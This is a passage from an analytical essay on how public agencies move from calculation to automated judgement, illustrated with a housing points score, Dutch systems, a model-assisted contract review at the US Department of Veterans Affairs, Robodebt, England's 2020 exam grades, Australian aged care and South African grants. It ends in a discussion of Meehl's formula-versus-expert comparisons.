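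In the causal version, taking one step makes the next more likely. Rizzo and Whitman stress that the next step need not become inevitable, or even very likely. This version can be true even where the line is perfectly sharp. The American law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that what matters is whether other people are likely to draw the line in a certain place, not whether somebody could.

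A blurred line can still be one of the causes. Lillo-Unglaube and colleagues describe experiments in which people decided whether an invented region deserved the status of "Outstanding Natural Beauty". For example, they read that a region with 224 species of large animals had qualified, and then considered one with 179. People were more willing to accept a region if a similar one had already qualified. If the first region was very different, they rejected the second, but many reconsidered when told that a region in between had qualified. Nothing was at stake in these decisions, so they are only weak evidence about what officials do over several years.

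### A points score for social housing

Suppose a town council has 3,000 households waiting for social housing and 400 flats to let each year. Its housing officers interview applicants, visit their homes and meet every week to decide who gets the vacant flats. One applicant lives with her two children in her brother's flat. The walls are damp and her son has asthma. Her brother drinks, and on bad nights she takes the children to a neighbour's.

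The drift begins when the council replaces the officers' notes with an electronic form, which has boxes for the number of people and bedrooms, the date of application, a doctor's letter and a notice to leave. Each officer used to judge which facts about a household mattered, but now the form's designer makes that judgement for everybody. The form has no box for the brother's drinking. An officer can mention it under "remarks", but the software cannot sort households by what is written there.

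The council then chooses a proxy. Officers used to judge how likely a household was to lose its home, which might take a visit and some awkward questions. The policy team decides that a written notice to leave is close enough, and easier to check. The brother has told his sister to be out by the summer, but he has not put it in writing. The policy team has judged what counts as a risk of homelessness, and the officer only checks whether a piece of paper exists. (Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, also relied on a proxy, average income.)

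Next, a committee of councillors fixes the weights and a threshold. The officers used to argue about whether a sick child in a damp flat was worse off than a man facing eviction. The committee settles all such arguments in advance:

| Recorded fact | Points | The mother | A single man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms lacking | 10 each | 20 | 10 |
| Doctor's letter | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Written notice to leave | 30 | 0 | 30 |
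| Full months on the list, up to 24 | 1 each | 14 | 24 |
| Total | | 54 | 64 |

The committee sets the threshold at 60 because about 400 households a year will reach it. The threshold therefore depends on how many flats the council has, not on how much hardship a family can bear. The man qualifies, although his parents live nearby and would gladly give him their spare room. The mother is six points short, and the computer has added her points correctly. If the committee had given 15 points for each missing bedroom, an equally correct sum would have given her 64 points and a flat, with no change in her circumstances.

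At first the score is only one item in the file. Then the council makes it the default, and the software ranks the households by score and drafts the offers. An officer needs to act only if she disagrees, in which case she must write a justification. She used to judge who needed the flat most, but now she judges whether a case is unusual enough to be worth the extra work. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a thesis on the authority of digital systems, describes the same shift from making the initial decision to evaluating it.

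The software also counts the justifications. A monthly report shows that one officer departs from the list in 3 cases out of 100 and another in 12, and the manager asks the second officer to explain why. Colleagues used to judge her decisions by her reasons, but the manager now judges them by how far they are from the score. She may depart from it more often because she visits more homes, which the report doesn't record.

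Within a few years, departures from the score fall to 1 in 100 cases. The council takes this to mean that the officers agree with the score, though they may have given up arguing. It removes the override, and the letters go out automatically. An officer can no longer judge that the mother's case is exceptional, and nobody considers it unless she appeals.

### Why one step might lead to the next

Volokh wrote mainly about legislators, voters and judges. He thought much of his analysis might also apply to administrative decisions but did not examine them closely. Several of his mechanisms fit the council well.

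An early step can lower the cost of a later one. Volokh imagines a town that is considering street cameras. 20 per cent of voters oppose them, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or permanent recordings, and 60 per cent want cameras with both. But 30 per cent of the supporters in each group think that any cameras would cost too much. Cameras alone therefore win with 56 per cent of the vote, whereas the full system would have got only 42 per cent. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection to the cost disappears, and 60 per cent support adding the rest. The town ends up with a system it would have rejected at the start, although nobody's opinion of surveillance has changed.

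The electronic form is the council's big expense, because the council has to buy software, train staff and enter 3,000 files. After that, a programmer can add a score in an afternoon. Councillors who would never have paid for a scoring system may accept one that costs almost nothing. The monthly report on officers is also cheap, because the software already holds the data.

An early step can also change attitudes. Volokh argues that busy people often treat the existence of a rule as evidence that the rule is right, because they reasonably assume that somebody looked into it. He expects this most where the question is complex, people have no firm views of their own and they trust the institution. A new housing officer may suppose that experts calculated the 30 points for a notice to leave, when the committee simply agreed on a round number. If she thinks the score measures need, she will think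 it fair that the manager counts departures from it as mistakes. This differs from the dependency Cooley describes, because she may be able to question the score but see no reason to.

People also tolerate small changes because they have little time for minor matters and risk looking petty if they fight over one. The council could take most of its steps through a software update or a memo. Nobody asks councillors to vote on whether a computer may refuse homes to families whose files no officer has read, though few would approve it.

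The removal of the override fits another mechanism, which Volokh discusses in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. People may abandon a middle position because it is a burden to run. To keep the override, the council needs trained officers, written justifications and managers to read them, all for one case in a hundred.

Volokh argues that a council that accepts the electronic form for its benefits can't be sure it will stop later, even if it could stop now, because the people who decide later may be different or may want different things. The officers who welcomed the form will not be the ones who decide about the override, and some of them will have retired.

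Slopes can also run the other way. If a local newspaper reported the mother's refusal, the council might give its officers more freedom than before. And if the council rejected every first step, including electronic forms, it would lose files and keep families waiting. Volokh points out that people can accept a useful first step more easily if something firmly blocks the outcome they fear. He is writing about constitutional rights, but a statute requiring an officer to decide every refusal could have the same effect.

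### Dutch student grants and traffic fines

The best-known account of a real change of this kind is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis. It describes two agencies that had once relied on "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion.

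The officials who awarded student grants used to decide whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. If a shopkeeper kept no proper accounts, they estimated what he could afford to pay for his child. Some people may regret the loss of this judgement, but officials sometimes used it unfairly. They gave girls less than boys on the grounds that a girl could sew her own clothes, and one head of department decided that a student he had seen arriving by car could pay for his own education.

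The office installed computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print the officials' decisions. To print decisions in a standard layout, it had to define standard categories of case. Once it had the categories, it knew which facts it needed and could standardise how it collected them. Automating the last step, the printed letter, forced the office to formalise the earlier steps, back to the interview. Volokh's article has no close equivalent of this mechanism.

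By the early 1980s the officials, though still formally responsible, in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail. At the new agency, staff typed in the students' forms, the computer decided, and a person considered the application only if the student objected. Ten years later the agency was beginning to do without the typists too, because students could enter the data themselves.

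Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning. If the driver got a ticket and did not pay, a public prosecutor and then a judge could consider why he had been speeding and whether he had endangered anyone. In 1990 the government moved most traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system. Cameras now photograph the number plate, and a computer sends a fixed fine. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing, but Bovens and Zouridis reported that by 2002 the law no longer allowed this.

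Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion at both agencies had passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who must decide what a vague term in the law means before they can program it. The designers of the student finance system, for instance, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every student in the country, rather than only those on one official's list. But if the faulty line of code can be found, a court can correct it more easily than the private habits of a hundred officials.

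Bovens and Zouridis call the change "insidious". Ministers and politicians approved new rules and paid for new computers, but never openly debated whether they wanted this kind of agency. Bovens and Zouridis propose remedies including parliamentary checks on software, publication of the decision rules, and hardship clauses that let citizens ask for a person to look at their circumstances.

In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis and Bovens returned to the subject with the legal scholar Marlies van Eck and reported that power had since spread to people even further from the individual case. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of software developers works in a separate building and proposes improvements. Managers have to approve these, but the developers largely steer how the system develops. Data analysts at the tax office look for patterns that suggest fraud, and so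 influence whom the inspectors investigate. In two older systems that van Eck studied, for child benefit and income tax, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process, which makes publishing the rules a weak remedy.

Some discretion also stays with front-line staff, who can choose what to enter. Zouridis and colleagues cite research that describes such discretion as concealed rather than lost. In the invented council, an officer who thought the mother deserved a flat could suggest that her brother put his demand in writing. That would add 30 points and bring her to 84. The file would show the notice to leave but not the officer's judgement.

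Whether this is a loss depends on what people want from officials. *Digital discretion*, a systematic review, suggests that such systems can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. The Dutch students, for example, were treated equally but no longer had an official who phoned to see how they were.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large "decision-making factories" that apply a legal framework to thousands of cases. Weggemans likewise warns against extending it to work such as teaching, nursing and policing. Decisions are easiest to automate when the law specifies which result follows from which facts, and much harder when it only lists interests for an official to weigh. Social housing decisions start out in the harder group, and the points score moves them into the easier one by replacing "consider the family's circumstances" with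 "if there is a doctor's letter, add 20".

### Handing a judgement to a language model

A conventional program needs that translation because a computer cannot run the instruction "consider the family's circumstances". Somebody has to decide that a doctor's letter is worth 20 points, and a court or a journalist can then object to that rule. A general-purpose language model doesn't need the translation because it follows instructions in ordinary words. The council could give it all 3,000 files and tell it to rank the households by need.

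This would have advantages, since the model could read the remarks and take the brother's drinking into account. But nobody would have decided what "need" meant, or how a violent evening compares with a damp wall. A points score moves that judgement to its designer, whereas the designer of this model may not have made it either.

Something close to this happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for former soldiers. In February 2025 President Donald Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, got the job of sorting the VA's contracts. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia finished the first version of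 his tool on his second day, using an AI model to help write the code. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without them.

The tool made plain factual errors. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Contract values are clearly right or wrong, and anyone could have looked them up in a public database. The tool also relied on older models, and Lavingia gave them only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. A current model could read the whole document and would make fewer such mistakes.

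The model's instructions, which ProPublica obtained and analysed, would have been a problem even if it had read the contracts better. They told it to spare work that directly supported patient care, but left much of the boundary unclear. They did not define the diversity programmes it was supposed to cut or explain how to recognise a reasonable price, so the model filled the gaps itself. It marked internet service for VA offices as munchable because the service was "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. Another contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model found no information about that contract, treated the work as administrative, and marked it munchable too.

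It is hard to say who judged that a hospital could do without its lifts. Lavingia did not, since he never considered that contract, and he told ProPublica he did not want cuts that would make the VA less efficient. He had written a few vague phrases, and the model's output determined what they meant in each case. His instructions corrected some earlier results, but only for contracts the model had failed to flag.

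Formally, the tool was decision support. Lavingia said nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and the VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But employees told ProPublica they could not see who had made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts among the nearly 600 the VA had cancelled, which does not prove that the flags were the reason. Two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, ProPublica reported.

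The VA case was a sudden jump. Lavingia needed no form, proxy or table of weights, and in two days he reached a point that the invented council took years to approach, so someone watching for gradual steps would have missed it. The mechanisms Volokh describes could still carry the practice further. Lavingia published his code, which would make the next review cheaper, and said it would have been "cool" if the whole federal government had used it. A VA spokesman called the review a "commonsense precedent", which encourages people to think of it as normal.

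### How to tell a slope from a series of choices

Many automated systems have never moved from calculation to judgement. Employers have calculated wages by computer since the 1950s, and payroll programs still do not decide who deserves a rise. Dutch child benefit is a good public example. The amount changes when the child turns 6 and 12, and in 2014 the computer made 77 per cent of the decisions, according to Zouridis and colleagues. Civil servants handled the rest, such as cases with a possible fraud risk or a connection abroad. Zouridis and colleagues also cite Norway's fully automated housing aid system, which a legal scholar described in 2005 as so conventional that nobody would call it AI.

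These systems refute the claim that calculation must lead to automated judgement. They are weaker evidence against a slippery slope in offices like the invented council, because applying a rule about a child's age takes almost no judgement. A better counterexample would be an office that had computed one part of a decision for decades and left a related part, which needs judgement, to its staff. The Dutch tax office comes fairly close. A computer decides about 90 per cent of the 11 million income tax returns it receives each year, while officials with discretion still assess many small and medium-sized businesses. But the officials' share of the work is shrinking, and an algorithm selects which cases they see.

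To show that a slope exists, a researcher would have to show that the first step made the later ones more likely. The order of the steps is not enough evidence, since a budget cut or a rise in applications could have caused them all. Volokh wanted to include case studies in his article but left them out because it was so hard to tell whether one legal change had caused another.

One test would compare councils that a higher authority required to introduce electronic forms with similar councils that don't have them. Councils that chose the forms may already have been keen on automation, so including them would prove little. If the councils that had no choice went on to adopt scores and drop the override more often than the others, the forms probably contributed. Researchers could also check the minutes of meetings for the reasons officials gave, since "we already hold the data" points to a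 slope, while "we have lost a third of our officers" points to a separate cause. They could also ask officials at the outset whether they would accept the final arrangement, and ask the same people again some years later.

By these standards, the two Dutch cases differ. The student grants look at least partly like a slope, because printing standard letters created a need for standard categories, although growing numbers of applicants also pushed the office towards automation. The traffic fines look more like a choice. Police and prosecutors began to computerise their records in the late 1970s, but for about ten years they judged the circumstances of each offence much as before. That largely ended in 1990, when a new law replaced individual assessment with a fixed fine.

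## Four public systems that put a formula where a judgement had been

Since 2015, governments in Australia, England and South Africa have replaced official judgements with formulas on a very large scale, and four of these systems were challenged in court, taken to an ombudsman or met with public anger. None of them used anything like a current AI model, and the central step in one was simple division. They are good tests of Cooley's warning because the harm had two sources that people easily confuse. Better calculations would have prevented some of it, but the rest came from letting any calculation settle the matter.

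### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits fortnightly, and the payment falls as the claimant's earnings rise. Claimants report their earnings to Centrelink, the welfare agency, which also receives annual earnings figures from the tax office. When the two records disagreed, a compliance officer used to investigate, and could ask the claimant or the employer for payslips. The officer could calculate the correct payment from known wages, but had to use judgement to decide whether the evidence of those wages was good enough to prove an overpayment.

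The government piloted an automated replacement in 2015 and introduced it nationally in 2016. Critics named it Robodebt. When the records disagreed, the system sent the claimant a letter asking her to confirm or correct her earnings online. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, the software spread the tax office's total evenly over the period the employer had entered. It then calculated a debt as if she had earned the average in every fortnight of that period.

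Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. (The rates and the claimant are invented.) Daniel works for 13 of the year's 26 fortnights, earns $1,600 in each, and claims no benefit. In the other 13 he earns nothing and correctly receives $500 each time. His employer tells the tax office only that he earned $20,800 that year, which averages $800 a fortnight.

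| Evidence used | Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | Payment due | Total for 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's payslips | $0 | $500 | $6,500 |
| Annual average | $800 | $150 | $1,950 |

The $4,550 difference becomes Daniel's debt, although he owes nothing. The division is correct, but the mistake is to assume that he earned the same amount every fortnight, which an annual total cannot show.

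Averaging does no harm to someone with a steady wage, and it can hide a real debt. At the same rates, a claimant who earned $200 every other fortnight and did not report it would owe $650 for the year, but her average of $100 would not reduce her payments. Averaging does the most harm to people who move in and out of work, the group unemployment benefits largely exist to support.

In theory the average was only a default, because Daniel could have replaced it with his payslips. But the burden of proof had shifted from officials to claimants, and a claimant who had moved house might never see the letter.

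In November 2019, after Deanna Amato sued over her debt, the government conceded in the Federal Court that an average had not been enough to prove it. When the court approved a settlement for other claimants in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

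The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the legislation. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Ministers and officials had defended the scheme by saying that averaging was nothing new, that anyone could correct the figures, and that the government had a duty to recover public money. Centrelink had used averages before, but the commission found that its earlier use was much more limited. The government does have a duty to recover overpayments, and a mismatch with the tax records is a good reason to ask a claimant for payslips, but the mismatch does not prove how much she owes.

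Most of this harm came from a bad calculation. If Centrelink had known what Daniel earned each fortnight, a fully automated system would have given the right answer, and he would have had no complaint. Some questions would still have needed a person, such as whether to waive a debt caused by the agency's own mistake. Robodebt is therefore weaker support for Cooley than its reputation suggests. The important judgement it removed was whether the evidence was good enough to calculate from.

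### England's exam grades in 2020

Better records could not have corrected England's 2020 exam grades, because the pupils never sat the exams. Normally, trained markers use academic judgement to decide how well each answer meets a mark scheme. When Covid-19 closed the schools, teachers judged what grade each pupil would probably have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ministers told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to prevent grade inflation. The teachers' grades alone would have given an A or A* to about 38 per cent of A-level entries, up from about 25 per cent the year before.

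Ofqual's model kept the rankings and, except in small classes, set aside the teachers' grades. It began with the school's recent results in the subject and adjusted them for how this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. In simplified form, the share of pupils at a given grade was:

C + r × (q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade. The model used national data and pupils' earlier exam results to predict p, the share of those past pupils who should have got the grade, and q, the share of this year's pupils who should get it. r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record.

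Suppose 20 per cent of a school's past mathematics pupils got an A or better, and the national data predict 22 per cent for those pupils and 27 per cent for this year's. If all the records are available, the school's share is 20 + (27 − 22), or 25 per cent. In a class of 20, the top five pupils in the teacher's ranking get at least an A. The sixth gets a B, even if her teacher is certain she would have earned an A. Her own earlier results count only as one twentieth of the class's results.

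Small classes were an exception, because a few past results don't reliably predict how the next pupils will do. Where a school had about five entries or fewer in a subject, the teachers' grades stood. Where it had between five and fifteen, the teachers' grades were given some weight. The exception made statistical sense, but the teachers' grades were generous and private schools had more small classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

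No teacher or official could raise one pupil's grade on the grounds that she deserved better. A school could appeal if Ofqual had used the wrong data, but a pupil could not challenge her place in the ranking. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, and about 2 per cent were higher. Pupils protested in the streets. Four days later the government and Ofqual abandoned the model and let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade.

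Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual at the time, later defended its work. Staufenberg (2021), in *The Interview*, reports that he called the task "an unsolvable problem", because the grades had to be accurate, free of inflation and acceptable to the public. He pointed out that the law obliged Ofqual to prevent inflation. In Ofqual's consultation, 54 per cent of respondents had agreed with the weight the model would give a school's past results, and 33 per cent had disagreed. He also said that teachers' grades were in many ways more biased than the model's.

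Taylor thought the model failed on legitimacy, not accuracy. From the pupils' point of view, the government had denied them the chance to show that they deserved a university place. He said people will not accept predictive algorithms that affect their lives in this way, which on his account means no version of the model would have worked. He also said that describing the failure as a malfunction obscures this lesson.

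He was right that better statistics could not have answered the pupil in sixth place, because a model could predict exactly how many A grades the school would have won without providing any information about her own paper. But accuracy and legitimacy are more closely connected than he suggested, because part of her complaint was that the grade might be wrong and she had no way to show it. The protests are also weak evidence about algorithms in general, since few pupils would have protested against a formula that raised their marks. Taylor himself said that the advantage of the teachers' grades was that they allowed so much inflation.

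Abandoning the model also caused problems. Staufenberg reports that the exam company Pearson withdrew its results for BTECs, a family of vocational qualifications, the night before they were due. Ofqual's model had not set most of those grades, but Pearson needed to align them with the more generous school grades. Some students waited weeks. The following year, teachers warned that pupils with top grades had received no university offers because universities had filled too many places in 2020. Taylor's own solution was to accept the grade inflation from the start and create more university places, which was a decision for ministers and beyond the scope of a grading model.

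Ofqual does not allow AI to be the primary marker or the only means of determining a student's mark. Williamson restates this position in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026. Ofqual's reasons are the requirement for human judgement in marking decisions and the risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency.

Some of these reasons may not last. Evidence could show that a particular AI system marks a particular exam accurately and fairly, and Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for allowing this with the right safeguards. She says that language models lack true understanding, but her example is BERT, a model from 2018, so her account of the technology is already dated. Her argument that agreement with human marks is not enough evidence is more durable. A program that rewarded length might agree with examiners most of the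 time, because good essays are often long, and still be marking the wrong thing.

The requirement for human judgement holds however well the AI marks, but it leaves open how much a person has to do. The AI saves little work if an examiner marks every script again, but if the examiner only monitors the overall statistics, nobody has judged the individual script. Williamson treats this as an unresolved question for the regulator. She also warns that examiners who mark less may lose their expertise, which is the dependency Cooley feared. Ofqual does support using AI to check examiners' marks, where the person judges first, as with Cooley's lathe.

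### The aged care algorithm in Australia

Australia now uses a formula to decide how much home care the government will fund for an older person, almost the same question as in the invented care claim. In 2021 a royal commission on aged care recommended replacing two separate assessment processes with one. Under the new system, which took effect on 1 November 2025, an assessor still interviews the older person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, but the software then sets the level of funding.

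*Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, describes how the tool works. The assessor can use up to eleven clinical tests, such as tests of memory or mobility. The algorithm considers what the person can do, then how well existing help meets her needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex. It accounts for these factors using equations with weights fitted to past assessments. It then assigns a funding level, and a separate algorithm sets her priority in the queue.

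The assessor cannot change the funding level. On the eve of the launch, officials prepared talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors. Officials were to explain that if the tool produced level 5 for ongoing home support, the assessor had to accept it because the rules allowed no other level. Assessors could override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor how often they used the override and to speak to organisations that used it in other cases.

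Liao, writing for the website Aged Care Guide, reports that early guidance had promised assessors an override. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove it before the 2024–25 budget. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* recounts that Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, felt "fury" that it had become prescriptive. The Australian government removed the override before the new system started, whereas the invented housing council gave up its own after years of disuse. The Australian case therefore looks more like a decision about money and consistency than a gradual slide, and few outsiders noticed that decision at the time.

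The department's main defence is consistency. It says people with similar needs should get the same funding, and that the algorithm is based on data from more than 22,000 assessments. It did collect 22,002 in a three-month trial in 2023. But the consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed the trial data, mainly considered whether they were good enough for a system that would run alongside funding decisions. It treated the possibility that a person would still make the final decision as important to its opinion. It did not examine whether the data were good enough for a system without human judgement, which is what the department used them to defend.

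Ministers also deny that the tool replaces assessors. In February 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that the algorithm relies on assessors recording their advice first (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This is partly true, because an assessor must judge whether a client "can" climb the stairs before entering an answer. But she judges each item separately, and if the total seems wrong to her even though every answer is right, she cannot act on that opinion.

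Complaints came quickly. Open Forum reported about 800 requests for review, and Liao put the number at 989 by about July 2026. The trade body Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so the requests probably represent less than 1 per cent of cases. This is not an error rate, because some people who requested a review will have been wrong about their entitlement, and others who got too little care will have been too ill or tired to complain.

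The calculation itself may be faulty. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* argues that each of the eleven tests is validated but that their errors compound. To take an invented figure, if each test were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all eleven would be right in only about 57 per cent of cases. The real effect is probably smaller, since many people take only some of the tests, and small errors can cancel out or leave the funding level unchanged. The department could measure the effect and correct it.

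Even a perfect formula would leave out whatever the tool does not record. In a prepared answer about hardship and other special circumstances, officials listed the algorithm's three stages and wrote that people with similar characteristics would get the same funding. That is a fair description of consistency, but it doesn't help someone whose difficulty is not among those characteristics. In another prepared answer, they wrote that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but could use culturally appropriate tests.

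The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises his report of 26 October, which found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt commission, one on explaining automated decisions and opening them to review, and the other on having a body to audit them. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that Anderson also said the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them.

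Anderson described many of the tool's results as inappropriate, but his investigation did not test whether they were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. He recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Such a law would be worth having even if these cases were rare, so his criticism of the override does not depend on knowing how often they occur.

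He also called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not one and that independent experts could examine it. Both were probably right, because the equations are simple enough for a statistician to follow, but the rules did not include them, so nobody outside the department could follow them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce the results.

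By early July 2026 the Senate had already passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party opposed, Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. Assessors could use the override where the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Rae said restoring it would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months, but Egan calls these figures unsubstantiated. If they are roughly right, they imply that assessors would often award more than the algorithm does, and that the algorithm therefore controls spending as well as measuring need.

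The bill still has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Rae offered instead to let officials refer a few difficult cases to the head of the department for a decision. The government expects this route to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms should report in the first half of that year. In August 2026 the Senate also passed a non-binding motion calling on the government to abolish the tool. In November a Senate committee repeated the call for a legal override, one of 19 recommendations listed in Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. For now, assessors have to accept the funding level.

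### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In Australia, an assessor still speaks to the person whose care is being decided, but an applicant for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant might never deal with an official. The government launched the grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 lockdown, for people with no income and no other grant. It pays 370 rand a month, about US$23. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the system and the court case against it in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

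The grant was digital from the start, so no official lost an existing power to award it. But people had historically judged claims of this kind, and someone assessing hardship in person can ask where a sum of money came from. The grant's software checked applicants against government databases and looked for income in their bank accounts. Regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the automated result as final. Appeals were also online.

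One income test checked whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. A woman with no income could lose the grant because her sister sent her 600 rand to buy school shoes for a nephew, even though the money wasn't hers to live on. A deposit could also be a loan, which would leave her poorer once she had to repay it.

At first 16 million people benefited from the grant, but by 2022 only 5.6 million did. The government had estimated that 18.3 million were in the target group, so the grant was reaching fewer than a third of them. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process. The totals don't show how many people the checks wrongly refused, since some may have found work as the lockdown eased and others may have given up on the online form. Still, recovery can't easily explain a gap of more than 12 million people whom the government still counted as destitute. The fall also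 let the government cut billions of rand from the grant's budget.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023, arguing that the procedure arbitrarily denied help to millions of people legally entitled to it. The government had presented the grant as temporary relief for the very poorest, and the constitution allows the state to extend social assistance gradually. That is a reasonable defence of a small grant or a strict income limit, but a poor one for refusing people who meet the limit because the software counted a loan as a wage.

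In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026.

The deposit test was a bad calculation. Better software could ignore single deposits or recognise loan repayments, and so refuse fewer people by mistake. But a bank statement does not record why a sister sent money, so some cases would always need an explanation, and the system had nobody to hear one. The online-only rule also shut out destitute people without a phone or data, and no improvement to the income test would have helped them. Gaffley concludes only that somebody must check that automated decisions meet the constitution's requirements, not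 that such decisions are inherently unlawful.

### The systems nobody hears about

All four systems became public knowledge through protest, litigation or official inquiry. Most automated decisions attract much less attention, and agencies disclose little about them. In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. According to a law firm's summary on the legal news site Mondaq, only four agencies (17 per cent) disclosed that they used automated decisions in the part of the website where they must publish information about their work. Another 39 per cent mentioned the subject there without confirming that they automated decisions, and 43 per cent did not mention it. None had published a policy or guidelines on it.

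Some of the agencies that disclosed no automated decisions may not have made any, since an agency can be permitted to automate a decision without doing so. But a citizen reading those pages could not tell which agencies these were. A person who doesn't know that an agency used a formula to refuse her is unlikely to ask what was in it. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies whether they use software to make or heavily influence decisions that seriously affect individuals. The Attorney-General will also lead work on wider regulation, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

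The known failures are not a fair sample. Journalists and courts rarely investigate a system that pays the right amount on time, such as Dutch child benefit, so well-run systems are under-represented. Harmful systems can stay hidden too, especially if each person loses only a little or has no lawyer. Robodebt sent its victims a demand for a specific sum, which they could check against their payslips. An older person who gets eight hours of care when a good assessor would have given her ten has no such document, and she may never learn that anything went wrong.

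## How accurate formulas, AI models and people are at judgement tasks

The officials whom formulas replaced in Australia, England and South Africa made mistakes too, so the failures there do not show that formulas decide worse than people. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, and formulas have usually done better. Most of these comparisons concern predictions, such as whether a prisoner will commit another crime, because later events can show whether a prediction was right. Judgement involves more than prediction, but a parole board or a doctor can seldom decide well without predicting something.

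### Meehl's comparison of experts and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical prediction" to mean an opinion that an expert forms in her head, and "statistical prediction" to mean a forecast that a rule produces from past rates. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sets out the conditions of Meehl's comparison. The question must have a short list of possible answers, the expert and the rule must work from the same information, and whichever does better on average over many cases is judged the better predictor. Recht accepts Meehl's results but thinks they apply to fewer decisions than people suppose.

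The earliest study Meehl found was about parole. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age, their offence and whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every favourable fact. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one reoffended. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. In 1928 Burgess compared his points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men:

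| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's rule (ten points or more means success) | 86% | 51% |

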